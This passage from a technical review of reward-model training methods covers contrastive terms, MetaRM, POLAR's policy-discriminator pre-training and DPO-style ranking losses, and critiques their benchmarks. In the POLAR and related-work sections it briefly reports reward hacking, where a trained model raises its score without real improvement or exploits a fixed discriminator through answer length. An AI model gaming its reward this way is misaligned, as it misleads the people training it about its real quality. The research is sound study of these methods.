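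The table also conflicts with the main results. According to the paper, SwAV used 50 prototypes and a β of 0.1. In the table, that setting gives 73.59%, below the ordinary reward model's 73.69%. The 74.09% in the main results matches the setting with 20 prototypes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their parameters might not be optimal and describe the work as a preliminary attempt.

### Goal-conditioned representations

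The preference label can determine a contrastive term's positives and negatives. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (Nath, Slack and colleagues, 2024) adapts a contrastive method from robotics, in which a network learns to predict whether an action leads towards a goal. Here, the goal is a later point in a good response.

For each preference pair, the training program picks two random tokens from the preferred response, one after the other, and takes their hidden states hᵢ and hⱼ. These form the positive pair. For the negative pair, it takes hₘ from the preferred response and hₙ from the rejected one. The contrastive loss is

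loss = −log σ( cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) ) − log( 1 − σ( cos(hₘ, hₙ) ) )

The published formula lacks the minus signs. The program adds half of this loss to the pairwise loss. Since cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, the contrastive loss can't fall below 0.63, even with perfect separation. It also can't separate the opening tokens of two responses that begin with the same words, because those tokens have identical hidden states in both.

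Nath and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 258,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to math problems. They measured AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random correct solution above a random incorrect one. They also tried a version whose goals came from randomly chosen solutions, often to other problems.

| Test set | Pairwise loss only | Goals from the same pair | Goals from random solutions |
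|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.805 | 0.852 | 0.801 |
| MATH | 0.618 | 0.708 | 0.626 |
| algebra222 | 0.850 | 0.879 | 0.832 |
| GSM-Hard | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.716 |
| ASDiv | 0.829 | 0.854 | 0.723 |
| MAWPS | 0.775 | 0.819 | 0.760 |
| SVAMP | 0.761 | 0.841 | 0.802 |
| Mean | 0.772 | 0.819 | 0.751 |

The version with random goals uses a contrastive term of the same form and weight, but on average it does worse than no contrastive term. The Fudan experiments lack this kind of control. The result shows that the benefit depends on which responses the loss compares. It also supports the earlier argument against relying on negatives from other prompts, since a wrong solution to the same problem forces the network to represent the error.

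Averaged over four PPO runs, the language model trained with the better reward model also solved more problems on each of the seven test sets than one trained with the ordinary reward model, with an average gain of 1.7 percentage points. However, the ordinary reward model was a weak baseline, since PPO with it lowered the language model's accuracy on four of the seven test sets.

The reward model's hidden states can also be used to filter solutions. Nath and colleagues averaged the final hidden states of all the correct training solutions and compared each new solution with this average, token by token. They started with another team's 50 solutions per problem, discarded any whose similarity fell below zero, and took a majority vote among the rest. Accuracy on MATH rose from 55.6% to 59.6%. Stopping each rejected solution when its similarity became negative would have saved 55.6% of the tokens.

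For unfinished solutions, this similarity correlates with the reward model's score at about 0.98. An unfinished answer can therefore score highly if it seems to be going well, which may be a problem in tasks such as creative writing, where completeness matters. Replacing the linear score layer with a small network lowered the correlation to about 0.9 but slightly reduced AUROC on most test sets.

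Evidence for ordinary conversation is weaker. With Llama 3 8B, accuracy on HH-RLHF rose from 68.2% to 70.5%. The test set has about 8,550 pairs, so this gain is too large for sampling error to explain, but Nath and colleagues list only one random seed. Their baseline is also more than five points below the one Chen and colleagues obtained with an older, smaller model, although the two groups used different held-out data. Nath and colleagues used a learning rate twenty times as high, so a better-tuned baseline might have reduced the gain.

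### MetaRM

The January 2024 report also describes MetaRM, which makes a reward model more discriminating by spreading out its scores instead of its hidden states. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) present it as a separate method in *MetaRM*. They observed that as PPO changes the language model, the reward model gives the language model's responses to the same prompt increasingly similar scores, which leaves little signal for PPO training. New human labels would help but are expensive, so MetaRM uses unlabelled responses from the current language model together with the old preference data.

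For k unlabelled responses to one prompt, MetaRM measures the spread of the scores as

J = (2/k²) · Σ σ( |rᵢ − rⱼ| )

where the sum runs over all pairs. With four responses, J is 0.375 if all the scores are equal and approaches 0.75 as they move apart. The scores in the running example give 0.61. Reversing the sign of every score would leave J unchanged while turning the ranking upside down, so J measures how far apart the scores are but not whether their order is right.

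Increasing J alone would therefore be dangerous. MetaRM uses it only to choose where to calculate the gradient of the preference loss L. Each training step has two parts:

θ′ = θ + η · ∇J(θ)
new θ = θ − α · ∇L(θ′)

The program makes a temporary move from θ to θ′, which spreads the scores of the unlabelled responses. It then calculates the preference gradient at θ′ but applies it to the original parameters θ. For a small η,

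L(θ′) ≈ L(θ) + η · ∇L(θ) · ∇J(θ)

The last term is lowest where a step that reduces the preference loss also spreads out the scores. The old labels still determine which response should score higher. With the unlabelled responses, training favours ways of learning those labels that also distinguish between new responses.

Dou and colleagues alternated between training the reward model and running PPO for several rounds, again with Llama 2 7B. The table shows wins and losses against the supervised model on 100 prompts, as judged by GPT-4.

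| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 to 12 | 39 to 9 | 51 to 38 |
| 2 | 65 to 4 | 62 to 5 | 55 to 30 |
| 3 | 69 to 3 | 73 to 4 | 67 to 19 |
| 4 | 64 to 5 | 67 to 6 | 78 to 17 |
| 5 | – | – | 72 to 20 |

Results improved for three or four rounds and then declined. In the fourth round on HH-RLHF, the reward kept rising while the language model's perplexity, a measure of how predictable its text is, began to fluctuate. The reward was no longer reliable, so Dou and colleagues still needed GPT-4 or human judges to decide when to stop.

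MetaRM's best round beat ordinary PPO by 54 to 15 on harmlessness, 65 to 5 on helpfulness and 62 to 31 on summaries. But this comparison favours MetaRM, because its language model had been through three or four rounds of PPO, while the baseline appears to have had only one. The researchers also chose the best round using the same kind of evaluation. A fairer test would run PPO with an ordinary reward model for the same number of rounds.

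MetaRM spread the scores of new responses more widely, but its accuracy on the validation set was about the same as that of an ordinary reward model. Wider gaps between scores are useful only if they reflect real differences in quality. Pukdee and colleagues trained linear score layers on four preference datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback. The size of the score gaps only partly explained which layers were most accurate, because accuracy also depended on how well the training comparisons covered the test comparisons. MetaRM adds no labelled comparisons to the training data.

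## Pre-training a reward model to tell policies apart

MetaRM and the SimCSE terms are meant to make better use of an existing set of labelled preferences. POLAR, short for policy discriminative learning, adds an earlier training stage that needs no labels, in which the network learns to recognize whether two responses came from the same language model. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University released POLAR in July 2025, and their paper, *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, appeared at NeurIPS that year.

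### Pre-training without human labels

An ordinary reward model takes a prompt and a response. POLAR takes a prompt x, a reference response and a candidate response, and scores the candidate. The same candidate can therefore get different scores with different references.

Each pre-training example starts with the opening of a document, up to 1,024 tokens long, from the kind of text used to train language models. The program picks two language models at random from a pool. One of them writes two continuations, y₁ and y₂, and the other writes a single continuation, z. With y₁ as the reference, the loss is

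loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁, y₂) − r(x, y₁, z) )

Training raises the score of the continuation that came from the same policy as the reference and lowers the score of the other one. Nobody has to judge the texts, because the policy that generated each one is already known.

The researchers call this a contrastive objective. In their conference slides, *Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) call continuations from the same model positives and those from different models negatives. The formula is the ordinary pairwise loss, or equivalently InfoNCE with one negative. The objective differs from the usual reward model loss in where the pairs come from and in its dependence on a reference.

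The pool contains 53 base models (which only continue text), 53 chat models, and 78 intermediate checkpoints of InternLM3-8B, one of the laboratory's own models. Two checkpoints of the same model probably produce similar text, which would make them hard negatives for each other. Almost 99% of the training tokens came from base models and checkpoints, so most comparisons were between continuations of documents, and few involved answers to instructions.

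Low sampling temperatures, which make the generated text less random, produced texts with too little contrast, while high temperatures distorted the models' characteristic behaviour. Some models got stuck in loops. The researchers shortened the repetitions but kept traces of them as a characteristic of those models. This shows a weakness of the objective, since looping can identify a model just as well as its knowledge or reasoning can.

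POLAR comes in two sizes, with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both started from InternLM2.5 language models. The smaller one trained on about 0.94 trillion tokens. The larger one trained on 3.6 trillion, which took 175 hours on 912 GPUs, or about 160,000 GPU-hours.

### Fine-tuning on ranked responses

Recognizing the source of a response is different from judging its quality, so a second stage uses human rankings. Company staff ranked three responses to each of about 150,000 prompts. If A, B and C are the responses from best to worst, the loss is

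loss = −log σ( r(x, A, B) − r(x, A, C) )

The best of the three ranked responses serves as the reference, and the loss trains the network to score the second above the third. The loss uses only this comparison, although the ranking contains three pairs. Because the reference is always the best response, the network never trains on a candidate that is better than its reference. This stage took about 8 GPU-hours for the larger model.

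Most prompts came from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, which supplied two responses per prompt. The researchers added a third from GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3. The HH-RLHF responses come from much older models, so the new response probably ranked first for many of those prompts. In those cases, the loss compares the two original responses using the stronger model's answer as the reference.

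### Rewards as ratios of probabilities

The argument for POLAR starts from the penalized reward that PPO maximizes. For a reward r(x, y), a starting policy π₀ and a penalty of strength β, define a new policy

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective shows that the average penalized reward of any policy π is

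β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, so π* is the best possible policy. Rearranging its definition gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The reward for a response y is the logarithm of the ratio of the best policy's probability of writing y to the starting policy's, plus a constant for each prompt. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* concludes that a reward model is in effect a policy discriminator and that developers can train it as one.

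The equation is exact, but the step from it to POLAR's loss is only approximate. With the prompt and reference fixed, the winning and losing texts in POLAR's pre-training data come almost independently from two distributions. By the result of Pukdee and colleagues, the ideal score is then close to

log( p(y | same source as the reference) / p(y | a different model in the pool) )

plus a constant. This resembles the reward equation, but the denominator describes an average over the pool instead of the policy that PPO starts from.

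The numerator also depends on how clearly the reference can be traced to one model. Suppose a model gives a certain answer 4% of the time, and the rest of a large pool gives it 1% of the time on average. If the reference clearly came from that model, the ideal score is log 4 ≈ 1.39. If there is an even chance that it came from some other model, the average probability of the answer is 2.5% and the score falls to log 2.5 ≈ 0.92. If the reference is a single word that any model could have written, the score is near zero.

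The ratio measures how typical an answer is of the reference's source, not how good it is. If a weak model wrote the reference, that model's typical mistakes would score well. The paper's derivation also has a sign error. It defines the distance between two policies as the average score, but the loss gives higher scores to policies that are closer together.

### How much the reference helps

The researchers tested preference accuracy on RMB, a benchmark with several ranked responses per prompt. They gave each reward model the top response as the reference and checked whether the model scored the second above the third. The best conventional reward model in the main comparison was right 54.8% of the time on STEM questions and 57.9% on creative writing. POLAR-7B reached 81.0% and 85.5%.

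A reference makes this task much easier, because the reward model can favour whichever candidate agrees with the reference. The researchers tested the conventional models without the reference and with it added to the prompt as a "desired output". They say they reported the better result, but their appendix contains higher baseline figures than the headline comparison. The table combines results from several of their tests.

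| Method | Reference | STEM | Creative writing | Average of all categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Reward-20B | No | 52.4% | 51.3% | 66.7% |
| InternLM2-Reward-20B | In the prompt | 60.7% | 60.5% | 64.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-27B | No | 54.8% | 56.6% | 72.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-27B | In the prompt | 52.4% | 60.5% | 70.6% |
| Similarity of text embeddings | Yes | 72.9% | 78.1% | 65.5% |
| 7B, fine-tuning only | No | 54.8% | 65.8% | 70.8% |
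| 7B, fine-tuning only | Yes | 77.4% | 86.8% | 76.5% |
| POLAR-7B | Yes | 81.0% | 85.5% | 76.3% |

With the better baseline figures, POLAR-7B's lead shrinks from 26 to 20 points on STEM and from 28 to 25 on creative writing. The comparison is still unfair because the baselines were not trained to use a reference, and adding one lowered their average accuracy.

The embedding result shows how informative a reference can be. This method uses a general-purpose OpenAI embedding model to pick the candidate whose text is more similar to the reference. Although it was not trained on preferences, it beats both conventional reward models by more than 12 points on STEM and 17 on creative writing.

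The fairest comparison is among the 7-billion-parameter models in the last three rows, which all learned from the same rankings. Adding references to fine-tuning raised average accuracy by 5.7 points, and adding POLAR's pre-training then lowered it by 0.2 points. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, references added 9.3 points and pre-training added 1.4. The large gains in the headline figures therefore come almost entirely from the references.

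The STEM and creative writing categories are also small. The published percentages fit test sets of 84 and 76 questions, which would give POLAR-7B's accuracy a standard error of about four points in each. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe GPT-4 in *WorldPM* as the benchmark's main annotator, with people checking its work, so the labels are not purely human preferences.

### Results in reinforcement learning

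Pre-training matters more when the reward model trains a language model. The researchers ran PPO on four language models with 1.25 million prompts. GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reference for each prompt. The table shows average scores on 20 benchmarks.

| Language model | Before PPO | WorldPM, 72B | POLAR-1.8B | POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3 8B | 56.49% | 60.49% | 62.60% | 63.18% |
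| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.36% | 49.64% | 52.71% | 56.33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.95% | 58.83% | 60.35% | 60.90% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64.49% | 67.15% | 68.55% | 70.47% |

WorldPM, which scores each response without a reference, was the strongest of the five conventional reward models in this test. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba and Fudan pre-trained it with the pairwise loss on about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, treating the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. The version in the comparison then learned from a further 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs. WorldPM therefore had a large pre-training stage too, although POLAR's researchers cite their lead over it as an example of beating reward models that lack pre-training.

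During PPO, POLAR also had information that WorldPM lacked, namely 1.25 million reference answers from stronger models. The researchers tried giving references to the conventional reward models too, but those models did better without them, so the published baseline results use none.

Imitating the reference answers does not explain the result. When the researchers fine-tuned directly on those answers, InternLM3 8B averaged 56.44%, no better than before, and Qwen2.5 32B averaged 65.82%, compared with 70.47% for PPO with POLAR-7B. An ablation on InternLM3 8B separates the effects of the labels, the references and the pre-training.

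| Reward model used for PPO | 1.8B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 56.49% | 56.49% |
| Fine-tuning only, no reference | 57.60% | 59.73% |
| Fine-tuning only, with reference | 59.45% | 60.76% |
| POLAR | 62.60% | 63.18% |

At 7 billion parameters, training an ordinary reward model on POLAR's rankings accounts for 3.2 points of the 6.7-point gain. References add 1.0 and pre-training adds 2.4. The model with references but no pre-training does slightly better than WorldPM, which has ten times as many parameters.

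Pre-training barely changed preference accuracy but clearly improved the language model. This may be because the preference benchmark only tests choices between two fixed responses, while the language model keeps producing new ones during PPO, and a reward model that has compared texts from 184 sources may handle unfamiliar responses better. But at 7 billion parameters, four of the 20 benchmarks account for 82% of the gain from pre-training. AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench test open-ended answers, and FoFo tests complex formatting. A reward model trained to recognize sources may push the language model towards the style of GPT-4o and the other reference writers, and the AI judges that grade AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard may give that style higher scores.

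The ablation also lacks a control for the extra training. Pre-training exposed the 7-billion-parameter network to 3.6 trillion more tokens, nearly as many as the 4 trillion used in its training as a language model. Training a network to predict the next token on the same texts, then fine-tuning it with references, would show whether the benefit comes from learning to tell policies apart or from more training.

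The claim that POLAR needs far fewer labels than other reward models is only partly right. The POLAR paper's comparison lists 40 million labelled samples for Skywork-Reward-8B, but elsewhere the paper gives 80,000 pairs, which is fewer than POLAR's 150,000 rankings. WorldPM used a hundred times as many preferences as POLAR, but they were existing forum votes and required no hired labellers.

### The scaling fit

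The researchers also trained five smaller versions, from 50 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 54 billion tokens. Validation loss L fell smoothly with the number of parameters N and the amount of computation C:

L = 0.9 · N^(−0.0425)
L = 2.4 · C^(−0.0342)

The fits are close, with R² values of 0.989 and 0.991, but the loss falls gradually. It drops by about 9% with ten times as many parameters and by about 8% with ten times as much computation.

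These formulas describe how well the network recognizes sources, and the range they cover does not reach either released model. They do not predict preference accuracy or the quality of the trained language model. Replacing POLAR-1.8B with POLAR-7B raised the benchmark average by 3.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.6 for InternLM3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. POLAR-7B also had almost four times as much pre-training data, so its size alone may not explain these gains.

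WorldPM's scaling results depend on what is measured. Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and tracked their loss on 12 test sets. More data and larger models steadily improved the detection of deliberately flawed answers. On questions with verifiable answers, the larger models improved on more of the tests. There was no trend on subjective preferences. The researchers suggest this is partly because some of those tests reward longer or richer answers, while WorldPM became less sensitive to style as it grew.

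### The cost of needing a reference

POLAR cannot score a response alone, because InternLM's *POLAR*, the official code repository, requires a reference answer for every prompt in both fine-tuning and scoring. For PPO, someone has to write or generate a suitable answer to each training prompt in advance. The model also has to process the reference along with each candidate, which roughly doubles the response text if the two are equally long. To choose among several answers to a new user's question, a system would first need another, trusted answer to compare them with.

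The more serious problem is that good answers can differ from the reference. One of the researchers' examples is the question of how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". The reference gives the correct answer, 3, in one sentence. A copy of the reference scores 0.69, a correct answer that counts through the letters scores −6.48, and a short wrong answer scores −9.52. Compared with the copy, the correct answer that counts through the letters therefore loses about 70% as many points as the wrong one.

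The repository repeats the example with a longer reference that includes the letter-by-letter count. The short correct answer now scores −6.71, only slightly above the −7.13 for an answer that counts three r's but concludes there are two. Developers therefore need to choose references for their form as well as their content. For open-ended tasks, the researchers suggest using several references per prompt to make the reward less variable. They report early signs that a reference from another prompt with a similar line of reasoning can work, which would reduce the cost, but they have not tested this systematically.

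A reference answer doesn't prevent a language model from exploiting its reward model either. *Echo-N1* (2025) used WorldPM as the reward for training empathetic conversation, both with and without a reference answer. Reward hacking, in which the score rises without a real improvement, began after about 3,000 samples without the reference and about 4,000 with it. The reference was used only to compute WorldPM's predicted probability that the new response was better. Since WorldPM scores each response separately, this presumably rescaled the rewards without changing which response to a prompt scored highest. The delay may therefore come from the bounded scale of the probabilities rather than from information in the reference.

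### Use and related work since 2025

Shanghai AI Laboratory has continued to use POLAR. For *Intern-S1* (2025), a model for scientific text and images, POLAR-7B was the main reward for open-ended conversation, and the references came from a mix of open and proprietary language models. The POLAR repository reports later results for Qwen3-8B, trained on a public dataset of reference answers. The model's WildBench score rose from 58.4 to 72.1, but its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics test rose only from 75.5 to 75.8. Neither project compares POLAR with another reward model.

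Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, used human peer reviews as references to train a model that reviews scientific papers. Raw POLAR scores have a standard deviation of about 10, so they rescaled each score s to

reward = 2 · tanh(s/10)

which keeps the reward between −2 and 2. They added separate rewards for format, searching and accurate citations. The trained reviewer's average POLAR score rose from −2.36 to −0.91, above GPT-5.2's −2.05. On a second measure of similarity to the human reviews, which was not part of the reward, it improved from 0.79 to 0.90 but stayed below GPT-5.2's 0.95. The lead on the first measure may partly reflect training against that same measure.

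No independent group appears to have repeated POLAR's pre-training, and its cost makes that difficult. Other teams have used the underlying idea on a smaller scale. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the pairwise loss to train a discriminator to score a teacher model's responses above a student's, and the score serves as the student's reward. With a 3-billion-parameter student, the pairwise loss gave better results than the usual classification loss. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that such a score favours whatever is characteristic of the teacher relative to the student. The score is the same kind of ratio that POLAR learns, but for one teacher and one student instead of a large pool of policies.

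These discriminators keep training as the student changes, whereas POLAR stays fixed during PPO. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) found that a language model could exploit a fixed discriminator through the length of its answers, and that refitting the discriminator during training suppressed this. Whether POLAR has similar weaknesses may depend on how well its broad pre-training covers the responses PPO produces.

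Reward models can learn from unlabelled data in other ways. *GRAM-R²* (2025) has a reward model label new examples and then trains on those labels. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trains a small scoring layer to rate real image captions above altered copies. Two such layers, trained on different halves of the alterations, tied on a reward benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in judging whether captions contained invented details. A version retrained on captions from the model being improved scored lower on every reward benchmark but reduced invented details in that model's captions.

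## Ranking losses applied directly to the language model

Many of the direct comparisons between ranking losses and the pairwise loss come from experiments that apply the losses to the language model itself, without training a new reward model. Researchers compute each response's score, called the implicit reward, from the language model's probabilities. In most of these studies, a reward model or GPT-4 ranked the responses, so the results provide little evidence about errors made by human labellers.

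### From a score to a probability ratio

The argument for POLAR used the fact that a reward equals β · log(π*/π₀) plus a constant for each prompt, where π* is the best policy for that reward and π₀ is the starting policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this equation in reverse. It defines the score of a response as

s(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π is the language model under training. The constant cancels in any loss built from score differences. DPO puts s into the pairwise loss in place of the reward model's score, and the gradient then changes the language model directly, without PPO. The same substitution works for the Plackett–Luce loss, the one-against-the-rest loss and any other loss that depends only on the K scores. If the implicit rewards of A, B, C and D were 1, 2, 0 and −1, every loss in the running example would have the same value as before.

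However, the score now measures how much the probability of a response has changed since the start of training. With β = 0.05, a score of 1 means that the response has become e²⁰, or about 500 million, times as likely. For a response of 200 tokens, this takes only a rise of about 10% in the probability of each token.

### PRO

Preference ranking optimization (PRO) dates from 2023 and comes from Peking University and Alibaba. Song, Yu and colleagues, in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, repeat the one-against-the-rest loss down the ranking, which gives the Plackett–Luce loss, and add a supervised loss on the best response y₁:

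loss = Plackett–Luce loss − β · log π(y₁ | x)

Here β is the weight of the supervised loss. A response's score is its average log probability per token, with no comparison to a starting policy. PRO also sets temperatures from a reward model's scores, which should make clearly worse responses count for more than nearly equal ones.

Song and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on HH-RLHF, then added responses from other language models to the rankings and sorted them with a reward model. They used a different reward model to score the results from 0 to 100.

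| Responses per prompt | Supervised training on the best | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original two | 48.83 | 52.75 | 55.35 |
| Plus one from Alpaca | 57.66 | 59.27 | 58.72 |
| Plus one from ChatGPT | 63.83 | 64.10 | 67.97 |

Adding ChatGPT's response raised PRO's score by 12.6 points and the score of plain supervised training by 15, so most of the gain seems to come from having a better response to imitate. PRO's lead over DPO with two responses must come from features of PRO other than ranking, because the Plackett–Luce loss is then the same as the pairwise loss.

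In an ablation that tested the ranking loss more directly, the order among the lower-ranked responses added little. When Song and colleagues kept only the first choice and dropped the rest of the chain, the score fell from 58.72 to 58.11 with Alpaca's responses and from 67.97 to 67.75 with ChatGPT's.

They also extended the rankings to five responses. Longer rankings generally helped. Adding more responses from ChatGPT kept helping, but those from Alpaca added little after the first. Variety also helped, as adding one response from Alpaca and one from Curie, a weaker model, worked better than adding two from Alpaca.

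### LiPO

*LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) compared seven losses on the same lists of responses. The Google team sampled eight responses per prompt from a 770-million-parameter model. An 11-billion-parameter reward model compared every pair, and each response's label was its average probability of winning. The table shows how often the trained models' answers beat reference answers, according to that reward model and to PaLM 2, a Google language model.

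| Loss | Summaries, reward model | Summaries, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, reward model | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on each score | 49.4% | 39.9% | 57.6% | 22.0% |
| Cross-entropy on each score | 64.1% | 49.3% | 71.4% | 25.7% |
| Softmax with graded targets | 75.4% | 58.6% | 73.2% | 28.9% |
| All pairs, hinge loss | 87.2% | 67.2% | 89.7% | 42.1% |
| All pairs, pairwise loss | 88.5% | 67.1% | 91.1% | 44.8% |
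| Plackett–Luce | 88.3% | 67.1% | 90.6% | 43.3% |
| LambdaLoss | 90.6% | 68.3% | 92.6% | 47.9% |

The pairwise and Plackett–Luce losses gave almost the same results. The largest difference, 1.5 points in dialogue, favours pairs.

The softmax did much worse, though possibly because of the labels. This loss divides each label by the sum of all eight to get a target probability. Average win probabilities over eight responses always sum to 4, and none can exceed 0.94, so even a response that always wins has a target of only 23%. If the next response beats all the others, its target is 20%. So the loss trains the model to leave almost no gap between the two best responses. The comparison did not include the one-against-the-rest loss, which gives the best response a target of 100%.

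LambdaLoss comes from research on search engines. It multiplies each pair's loss by the weight

weight = |Gᵢ − Gⱼ| · |1/log(1 + placeᵢ) − 1/log(1 + placeⱼ)|

where G = 2^label − 1 and the places come from the model's current scores. Pairs count for more when their labels differ widely and when the model places one of them near the top. If we derive the labels in the running example from the order alone, the share of the loss due to A and B rises from 59% to 66%, while the share due to C and D falls from 14% to 2%. The method largely ignores mistakes at the bottom of the list.

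Human raters compared three summaries side by side and chose the one from the LambdaLoss model in 40% of cases, the pairwise model in 19% and the Plackett–Luce model in 16%. For dialogue, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%. Most of the losses also worked better with lists of more than two items, but only LambdaLoss kept improving reliably as lists grew.

Liu and colleagues ran one test on human rankings, using 2,600 prompts with three responses each from the OpenAssistant dataset. The model trained with LambdaLoss won 27.1% of comparisons with the reference answers, compared with 25.5% for the pairwise loss and 23.5% for Plackett–Luce. With only 155 validation prompts, the gap between the pairwise loss and Plackett–Luce is three prompts.

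### InfoNCA

At Tsinghua University, Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, derived a loss called InfoNCA for responses with numerical ratings. It has the same form as ListNet, a softmax loss with a target probability for each response, and computes the targets from the ratings rᵢ:

tᵢ = exp(rᵢ/α) / Σ exp(rⱼ/α)

A developer can make InfoNCA's targets as sharp as they like by lowering α, but can't do this with the targets in LiPO's softmax. As α approaches zero, the best response's target approaches 1 and InfoNCA becomes the one-against-the-rest loss, which is the DPO loss when there are only two responses.

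The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, always keeping the best response and varying how many worse ones they included. The same test included NCA, a companion loss. The MT-Bench scores are multiplied by ten.

| Responses per prompt | InfoNCA, MT-Bench | InfoNCA, AlpacaEval | NCA, MT-Bench | NCA, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.8 | 90.7% | 73.2 | 89.9% |
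| 3 | 75.9 | 90.2% | 73.3 | 90.3% |
| 4 | 76.3 | 92.4% | 75.2 | 90.3% |

The average of the four columns rises from 81.9 to 83.5, so poor responses are worth keeping. Getting the same benefit from pairs was harder. DPO on all six pairs scored 73.8 on MT-Bench, compared with 73.4 for DPO on the best response and one other. In comparisons with that second version, people preferred the answers from DPO on all six pairs 48.1% of the time and InfoNCA's answers 56.9% of the time. This difference may come from the labels, because InfoNCA used GPT-4's ratings while DPO used only the order.

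### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The DPO and InfoNCA losses depend only on differences between scores, so they can fall while the language model becomes less likely to write the preferred response. A separate reward model has no equivalent problem. Suppose β is 0.1 and two responses both start with a score of 0. If training lowers the log probability of the preferred response by 5 and that of the rejected one by 15, their scores become −0.5 and −1.5, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31. But the language model is then less than 1% as likely to write the preferred response as it was before. The lost probability has gone to other responses, possibly ones that nobody ranked.

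Chen and colleagues observed that the likelihood of preferred responses fell during DPO training, and their theory shows why the loss permits this. The best score under InfoNCA is r(x, y)/α + C(x), where C(x) can be any function of the prompt. If training covered every possible response, C(x) would be fixed because probabilities must sum to 1, but with only two or four responses per prompt, it is almost unconstrained.

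This explains why the preferred response's likelihood can fall, but not why it falls more often than it rises. One plausible reason is that the two responses share many words and phrases, so making the rejected one less likely also makes the preferred one less likely.

NCA removes this freedom by judging each response on its own. Its loss is

loss = −Σ [ tᵢ · log σ(sᵢ) + (1/K) · log σ(−sᵢ) ]

The first term raises a response's score in proportion to its target, and the second lowers every score. They balance at sᵢ = log(K · tᵢ), so a response with an above-average target should end with a positive score, meaning it has become more likely. For a preference pair, the targets are 1 and 0, so the preferred response's score settles at log 2 ≈ 0.69.

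The difference between DPO and NCA is clearest when the rejected response's score has fallen far. If the preferred response scores −0.5 and the rejected one −5, DPO pushes the preferred score up by only 0.01, because the gap is already wide. NCA pushes it up by 0.43, whatever the rejected response scores.

In the Tsinghua experiments, NCA made preferred responses more likely. The researchers also trained two Mistral models on preference pairs for reasoning tasks and averaged the results over eight benchmarks.

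| Model | Before | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 24.5% | 25.5% | 35.7% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 56.3% | 50.1% | 57.9% |

For the smaller model, three sets of arithmetic word problems account for nearly all of NCA's lead over DPO. Chen and colleagues suggest that a fall in the preferred response's likelihood does the most harm in reasoning tasks, where that response is often the correct answer. They recommend DPO for tasks such as summarizing, where the preferred response is only the better of two. DPO also collapsed at some of the settings they tried, so part of the gap may depend on tuning.

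PRO's supervised loss is another remedy because it directly raises the likelihood of the best response. Removing only that loss or only the temperatures did little harm to PRO's reward. Removing both cut the score with Alpaca's responses from 58.72 to 32.33, and the model's text lost almost all its overlap with the reference answers.

### SWEPO

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *SWEPO*, object that a plain softmax loss treats all negatives alike, whether they are mediocre or terrible. This is true of the labels but not of the gradient, which is larger for negatives that the model scores highly. SWEPO brings the ratings back in. Responses rated above the prompt's average are positives, the rest are negatives, and the loss is

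loss = −log[ Σ wᵢ · exp(sᵢ) over the positives / Σ wⱼ · exp(sⱼ) over all responses ]

The weight w grows with the distance between a response's rating and the average rating. Suppose A, B, C and D in the running example are rated 9, 7, 4 and 2, and w is the squared distance from the average of 5.5. D's share of the downward push then rises from 27% to 67%, and A's share of the upward push rises by the same amount. The weighting shifts the downward push from hard negatives to clearly bad responses. It also leaves A and B unordered, since both are positives.

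Gupta and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and tested it on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Loss | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 9.29% | 12.61% |
| One positive, no weights | 10.73% | 15.19% |
| Several positives, no weights | 11.14% | 16.06% |
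| Weighted by distance | 11.70% | 16.30% |
| Weighted by squared distance | 11.94% | 16.64% |

Using all four responses made more difference than weighting them. The weights added 0.8 points to the ordinary win rate, less than its standard error of about one point. On the older version of AlpacaEval, the squared weights did slightly worse than no weights.

### RCPO and the cost of separate pairs

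The experiments so far used models from 2023 or earlier. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, October 2025) tested newer models with ranked choice preference optimization (RCPO), a framework that can turn many statistical models of choice into a training loss. Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a Skywork-Reward-V2 model ranked them. The table compares ways of using these rankings. "Top two" means the loss uses the order of the two best responses and treats the other three as tied for last.

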